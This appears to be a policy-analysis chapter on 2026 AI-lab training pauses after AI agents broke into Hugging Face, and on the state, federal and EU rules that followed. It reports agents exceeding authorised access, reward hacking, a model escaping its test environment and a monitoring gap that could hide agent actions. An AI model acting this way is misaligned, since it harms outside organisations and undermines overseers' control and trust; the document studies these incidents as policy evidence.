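Anthropic had responded to private warnings that spring. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to win rewards without doing the work. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features.

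No public scandal had forced Anthropic to do any of this, so a developer in a race will sometimes make considerable sacrifices for safety because of evidence that only its own staff have seen. But much of the work also served Anthropic's own interests, because it was worried about attackers stealing its models and because a model that has learned to cheat is a worse product. Anthropic also largely overlooked tests run by other organisations, where the incidents reported on 30 July took place.

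### What the developers stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic's November delay affected pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or held back | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
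| July and August | OpenAI | Some research use of its most advanced models, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Partly by 18 August |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | Mostly by 31 August |
| By mid-September | Meta | The release of a Muse model | Not known |
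| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1 October |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Pretraining planned for January |

Google and xAI are not known to have paused anything.

OpenAI's first pause, which overlapped with its August pause of work on Astra, was partial. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI continued smaller training runs, partly to gather evidence about how its models behaved before starting the largest one. Because that run was only planned, outsiders can't tell how many days the pause delayed it.

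The second pause was broader, although a much smaller incident prompted it. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI called it the first security incident of its kind since the attack on Hugging Face. This time the company stopped training its most capable models altogether. It had apparently become less tolerant of small failures since July, the opposite of normalization of deviance.

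### How OpenAI's September pause ended

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but did not say so until 23 October. For about three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements, including a rival deciding whether to hold back as well, would have thought training was still paused.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the terms on which OpenAI resumed:

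- Its most advanced models train without live internet access and use a stored copy of the web instead.
- Teams of AI agents keep looking for ways out of the training environment.
- The results feed into a safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe enough to continue.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is stricter than checking a model shortly before its release, which can be too late, since the July break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing the models. But OpenAI said it was still building towards full safety cases, and for now the company itself decides whether its documentation is good enough.

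OpenAI also has no public test for relaxing the rules. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain which improvements would justify restoring the models' broader access. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs similarly lacked a public test.

Independent checking also lagged. On 22 October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

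### What carried on

Developers kept launching new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest training run restarted. It later released GPT-6.1 Sol, and xAI released Grok 4.7. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches.

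Customers noticed little because companies train and test their products well before releasing them, so a pause in training need not affect the current season's launches. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model being held back. This counts as a delay on the scale of responses because OpenAI says it needs more time, but the company has not said when the delay will end.

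### A letter that asked for brakes on everyone

In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would become too fast for people to understand or control. The letter does not mention the break-ins.

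The letter's signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing all frontier AI development, rather than asking their employers to stop. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This request fits an assurance game, in which each side will hold back only if it expects the others to. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge of the possible need for coordination. He also wanted developers to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

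Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised its plan in three steps:

1. Companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

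Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and made the same commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

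But a chief executive who says everyone should slow down gives up nothing until everyone does. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. They name competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a joint effort.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less enthusiastic. A few days later, he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent, because a company can fix its own problems without a joint agreement, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to slow down further and is afraid of being overtaken, possibly by Meta.

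OpenAI described this fear on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It decided to publish its progress on perplexity, the measure it had proposed for common limits. Those figures mostly show rivals how capable its models are. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, information of this kind often made disaster more likely, because a leader that knew a competitor was close cut its precautions.

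### Did any rival gain from the pauses?

Google is the most obvious candidate. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article about Amodei's proposals. Google claims the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI did not have a GPT-6.1 Astra to compete with them.

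But Google must have done much of the work on these models before OpenAI's September pause began, so the pause can't explain how good they were. It could have affected only how many customers chose them, and no public figures separate that effect from other changes in the market. If OpenAI fell behind in training, that would show up in later models.

Amodei wrote in a November essay that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a developer with a three-month lead, an 11-day stop would use up about 12% of that lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay about 46%. These are upper limits, since they assume that the stop delays all other work by the same amount and that rivals do not slow down. Neither assumption held in August, when OpenAI continued its smaller runs and Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, had paused some training of its own.

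OpenAI and Anthropic both say that delay weakened their competitive position. OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. These claims are plausible, though both companies have an interest in appearing to make sacrifices.

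### Why the companies paused

The need to repair their security can explain most of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in August. They stopped the kinds of work in which a model might escape, strengthened the barriers, and started again. A company with no fear of catastrophe would still have to do this.

They also had legal reasons to be careful. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but another victim might be less forgiving. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

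In the simple race model, a firm gains nothing by pausing alone if a catastrophe caused by its rival would hurt it just as badly. It can gain by pausing alone if the harm falls on the firm that causes it. Once OpenAI had admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, it would have been blamed if they had broken into another company the following week, whatever Google was doing, so it could protect itself by pausing alone. The August pauses are therefore good evidence that developers respond to accidents they will be held responsible for, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a danger they share with everyone.

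Security and liability don't fully explain OpenAI's pause. The security news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security, and OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. A stronger barrier around the training environment would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra stay within its authority once customers were using it. But customers don't want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

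Anthropic's delay in November is the hardest to attribute to an accident, because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Preventing theft protects Anthropic's property as well as the public.

Fear of catastrophe could also explain why Anthropic delayed without stopping. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter supposed that Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a six-week delay lowered its chance of finishing first to 45%, the delay would have to raise the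 80% to a little over 82% to keep the overall chance at 70%, which careful work might achieve. Dropping out would lower the overall chance to 60%. A developer that believes it is the safest one can therefore sincerely fear catastrophe and still be unwilling to stop.

Employees may have pushed in the same direction. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning of the danger to humanity. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios column, describes reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. But senior people at both companies signed the July letter, so the staff's influence is hard to separate from the leadership's.

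Competition for staff can reward caution. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious reason to tell this story, but if he is right, competition doesn't always push developers to go faster, because one that ignores a well-known danger could lose the engineers it needs to compete.

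The share offerings are the least convincing explanation, because they could have pushed either way. Another break-in just before a sale would have been embarrassing, but investors also pay for fast growth. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public that year while its safety work continued, so in its case at least, the safety problems seem to have affected the offering more than the other way round. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, which raised $81.3 billion according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and started trading on 19 November.

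### How much the pauses cost

A sceptic can point out that none of the known stops in training lasted more than a few weeks, that most covered only part of a company's work, and that the companies decided for themselves when they had done enough. Anthropic, for example, continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date, and a commenter on LessWrong asked how anyone would know whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between stages of training.

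Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October, as a choice to put off pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even this writer, who is critical of Anthropic, believes that the company delayed something. The prospectus also listed safety measures among the business risks, because they could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

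Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning Amodei publicised the six-week delay. This is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. But the delay evidently didn't frighten investors into selling.

People who expect AI to be very hard to control think all of this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks one. Compared with a slowdown of many years, the difference between an 11-day pause and a 42-day pause is small.

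The opposing argument is that these companies gave something up voluntarily. They could have fixed the security holes while training continued, as many software companies would have done. Instead, OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice, and then held back a flagship model while Google was launching new ones. Tobacco companies did nothing comparable in the 40 years after the 1950 studies. Ethyl's suspension of sales in 1925 lasted far longer than any of the AI pauses, but Ethyl had patents to protect it from rivals.

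Both sides describe the same behaviour fairly accurately. OpenAI and Anthropic acted when they had a specific problem to fix, as with their safety frameworks, and they were willing to lose weeks of training to fix it.

The companies may understand the causes better now, which would make future pauses shorter or less necessary. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. This suggests that finding and repairing flawed tasks before training on them would help. But Anthropic does not think that cheating during training is the only cause. METR wants independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedy would work. The Decoder's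 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, longer than OpenAI's September pause.

### The six questions answered

1. What did people know, and who knew it? OpenAI's own systems held signs of the problem from May. The public learned of the attack in July, and Anthropic found its own cases by looking for them afterwards.
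2. How legible was the evidence? Nobody could reasonably deny the break-ins, because the victims were real companies. Working out why the agents had done it took experts with access to OpenAI's records.
3. Who bore the harm? Mostly the organisations that the agents entered, though the developers faced embarrassment and possible legal claims.
4. What would it have cost a firm to act alone? Some weeks of training, and in OpenAI's case the sales of a flagship model. No outsider has measured the loss.
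5. What did the firms do? OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing, improved their security and delayed some models. Google and xAI kept releasing models without any known pause.
6. What finally changed their conduct, and after how long? The attack on Hugging Face changed how OpenAI and Anthropic tested and trained their models within weeks. By early December 2026 it had not led any of the leading developers to stop building more capable ones.

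## Governments as the audience for evidence about AI

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause training in 2026 and when to start again. Many of their staff had wanted something firmer, and they addressed their July letter to the American government instead of their employers. Such appeals rest on a simple argument:

1. A developer that acts alone on evidence of danger loses ground to its rivals.
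2. A regulator can bind every developer at once.
3. A regulator doesn't lose market share by acting.
4. People with evidence of danger should therefore take it to regulators.

In the simple race model, a firm whose rival is racing gains 35 by racing too when the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If a government imposed a fine of more than 35 on any firm that raced, each firm would do better to pause whatever the other did. Only the government would have to believe the evidence. The firms wouldn't have to trust each other or agree about the danger, because a firm that put the risk at only 5% would still pause if the fine exceeded 47.5.

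### Testing the argument

A developer can sometimes act alone without ruinous consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work for weeks after the break-ins, and developers have added affordable safeguards that no law required. They are much less likely to take an expensive or open-ended precaution alone, so regulation could make the most difference for precautions of that kind.

A regulator can bind only the companies within its reach. New York's new AI law applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the company is headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But the United States has little power over a Chinese developer that doesn't do business there. If the government in the race model could fine only one of the two firms, that firm would pause while its rival raced, and the risk of catastrophe would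 stay the same.

Governments compete with one another for tax revenue, jobs and military advantage, much as developers compete for market share. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) praising the proposal for stressing "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership". On climate change too, governments were afraid to act alone even though they accepted the evidence.

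Companies also lobby. The CCIA, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About 94% of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, based on its own assumptions. Such lobbying often fails. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto.

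Colorado backed down on its 2024 AI law after xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it, replacing the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

Regulators depend on developers for much of the evidence. OpenAI, for example, wrote the main account of the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator that can't run tests or inspect records has to trust what the company discloses.

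Officials may also draw conclusions the researchers did not intend. An official with no background in AI who was told that a model had tried to copy itself to another computer might think that the company had found a fault and fixed it. A model that could break into a power station would probably alarm the same official much more, but it might also make them want such a model before China has one.

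### Kingdon's three streams

A government can have evidence for years without acting on it, and John Kingdon's account of policy windows helps to explain why. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and described three streams that run mostly separately:

- Problems. An accident or a new set of figures makes officials notice something they had been living with.
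- Solutions. Specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics. Elections, public opinion and organised interests change what politicians are willing to do.

A window opens when the three streams come together, usually after a shock or an election. Advocates who already have a proposal then try to present it as a solution to the problem under discussion. The window can close quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel that a small step has dealt with the matter. Evidence of danger mainly affects the problem stream, so researchers can fully convince officials that a problem exists and still see no action.

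### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to publish a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon.

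Supporters of California's SB 1047 relied on forecasts of what future systems might do, because no AI had yet caused the catastrophic harm the bill was meant to prevent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and objected that a law aimed at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones.

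### How much evidence should a law wait for?

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice the same month. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any bill, but they disagreed that lawmakers should wait for observed harm. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They also counted simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with other industries as evidence.

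They worked through three comparisons:

- Tobacco companies lobbied for a single line of warning on the packet instead of something stronger. Weak federal rules then overrode states that wanted to do more.
- Bommasani and colleagues think that independent assessment of energy companies' climate forecasts could have given policymakers evidence they could trust.
- Researchers warned about the internet's poor security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program, meant to count the machines online, spread to between 5 and 10% of them in a day. The government prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses stayed.

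The internet case is the closest to the AI break-ins of 2026, because the program did something its author hadn't intended and couldn't stop. It also shows the risk of treating such an event as a single crime, as officials did.

Bommasani and colleagues said that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check the claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that somebody collect reports of harm after a product is released. They also listed evidence that had appeared since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Much of this evidence came from the developers' own reports, so the state was relying on voluntary disclosure while it considered making disclosure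 compulsory.

Casper and colleagues, writing four months earlier, were more worried about the phrase "evidence-based policy" itself. They argued that the available evidence is biased. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some effects of AI are hard to measure, and there is no record of harms that have never happened. Companies that would bear the cost of regulation also fund much of the research.

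Readers of one quiz had to match three quotations to their sources: a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a scientist arguing against action on climate change in 1990, and Lofgren and her colleagues writing about AI in 2024. The quotations sound very alike. The similarity shows how easily people can use a call for more evidence to delay action, but it doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong. Forecasts of harm sometimes shrink, as estimates of ozone loss did in the early 1980s.

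Their distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now. They proposed 15 process rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

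In the same paper, Casper and colleagues objected that an earlier article calling for evidence-based policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to industry. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, Li as one of its three leaders. But the report recommended several of the same process rules as Casper and colleagues, so these ties don't seem to have pushed it towards delay.

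The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both would require disclosure without waiting for proof of harm. Neither says how much evidence a government should have before it orders a company to stop, although what a developer most needs to know about its rivals is when they would be ordered to stop. Compulsory disclosure is also politically risky because, as Kingdon's account makes clear, legislators may feel they have dealt with the danger once companies publish reports about it.

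### State laws on disclosure

California's next law, SB 53, was milder. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It drew on the report's recommendations, so its authors could cite work that Newsom himself had requested. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not require an audit or let anyone order a halt.

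New York followed a similar path. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a softer law and signed the final version in March 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) lists its main duties for the largest developers from January 2027:

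- publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year
- publish a report on each new or substantially changed model before releasing it
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk
- send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company

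Hochul opened a registration portal in November. In the remarks Infobae quotes, she appealed to principle more than to test results, saying New York was putting "communities above corporations". The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. If the centre gets good access, the state could rely less on developers' own tests.

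Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in January 2027, goes further by adding independent audits of whether developers comply. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

These laws might have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 was already in force, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that reasonably suggest one. OpenAI named its own models within days of the attack becoming public anyway. An earlier report might have helped in May, when OpenAI's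 agents first communicated in unexpected ways, but only if staff had noticed and thought it serious enough to count as an incident.

The quarterly summaries could be more useful, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models still in testing, and a report published at release would have come too late.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is 0.006% of a year's sales. Companies may still comply to protect their reputations, but fines this small would hardly affect a decision about whether to delay a valuable model.

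### Europe can take a model off the market

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

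The preamble to the EU's AI Act names dangers that were mostly still forecasts when legislators approved it in 2024, including models that help with chemical or biological weapons and models that copy themselves. European legislators were therefore willing to regulate based on roughly the kind of evidence that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected the same year.

The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, which gives outside researchers an official place to take their evidence.

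These powers come closer to a halt than anything else in these laws, but they cover only the European market. Even if the Commission cut a developer off from its European customers, it couldn't stop the developer from training the same model in California and selling it elsewhere.

### Washington after the break-ins

After the break-ins of July 2026, Washington could not deny the problem, and Congress had several bills to choose from. But in September, Axios reported that President Trump had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating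 them.

The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December officials met the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

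| Deadline | What the companies will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did in July, so the evidence probably influenced the accord's provisions, but it did not lead the administration to make any of them compulsory. Companies could also accept the proposals easily, since OpenAI and Anthropic had offered to admit outside evaluators more than two weeks earlier.

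A voluntary accord can still help in an assurance game if each company can see that the others are keeping it. Google and xAI, which had not announced any pause, accepted the same deadlines as OpenAI and Anthropic. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and want common audit standards. How much this reassures them will depend on whether auditors' findings reach anyone outside the company that hired them.

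On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Such inquiries can bring out documents that companies would rather keep private, but they don't by themselves require companies to change their products.

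Trump also discussed AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they agreed safety measures were necessary. In late September the United States announced an ongoing dialogue between the two countries and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. This begins to address the fear that China would carry on if America slowed down, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down. In October Trump created a task force under his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, to keep America in the lead.

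### Who gets to make the rules

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state rules. EPIC, the privacy group that criticised Colorado's new law, replied that the FTC lacks the authority to override those rules.

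Only Congress can settle the matter with a new statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, for federal law to override state AI laws for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

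In exchange, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). On the same panel, the chief executive of the trade group CCIA argued that companies need a single national standard and that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. But most of the new requirements in New York and California apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the concern about small businesses is a weak objection to those states' laws. The tobacco case also gives states a reason to worry that a mild federal rule could replace stronger state rules.

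On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rule a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

### The window after the midterms

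In the elections of November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will control both from January. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two subjects, which makes the mandate less clear. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, but some of them may have been angry about electricity bills and had no opinion about whether AI could escape human control.

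Legislators have many AI proposals for the new Congress. One from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Another would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. About two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to investigate the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond.

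Trump can still veto any bill. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Under divided government, measures that some Republicans already support, such as audits and incident reports, therefore have a better chance of passing than a general pause.

| Measure | Disclosure | Outside checks | Power to halt | Status in December 2026 |
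|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes | Yearly audit | Barred release if the risk was unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Yes | None required | No | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes | None required | No | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes | Independent audit | No | Starts January 2027 |
| AI Act, European Union | Partly public | Commission can run tests | Can remove a model from the European market | Enforceable since August 2026 |
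| White House accord | Plans for internal controls | External auditor | No | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Yes | Independent audit | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Proposed |

### Courts, insurers, investors, customers and staff

Courts can make it expensive to ignore evidence, as they eventually did for tobacco companies. In November 2025 Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with them, after families had sued it over teenagers' suicides and regulators had begun taking an interest. Two bills now before Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable when AI agents break into computers.

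Lawsuits depend on documents, and lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might read about later. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes compulsory records especially valuable. A developer that has to assess a risk in writing knows that a jury may ask how it responded. But a court acts after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

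Insurers can act earlier by charging more or refusing cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, W. R. Berkley and another large insurer had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. Such exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, but developers could lose sales if those companies became unwilling to carry the risk themselves.

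Investors have often pushed the other way. An activist shareholder helped turn BP back towards oil, and some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted its chief executive to say less about danger. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, shareholders can sue if the company misleads them about a serious safety problem. That gives the company a reason to disclose evidence, but not necessarily to slow down.

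Customers respond most readily to risks that fall on them. Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023 after employees pasted confidential code into it. That August, OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. A hospital or bank could similarly refuse to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. It has much less reason to refuse one that follows them just because its developer's research might endanger everyone.

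Staff have more influence than their numbers suggest, because developers compete for them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. Staff influence doesn't always favour caution, since the board they overruled had a formal duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

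Employees can also supply evidence that outsiders would not otherwise see. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the requirement after journalists exposed it. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 now make it safer for some employees to tell California's authorities about a serious danger that their company has not disclosed.
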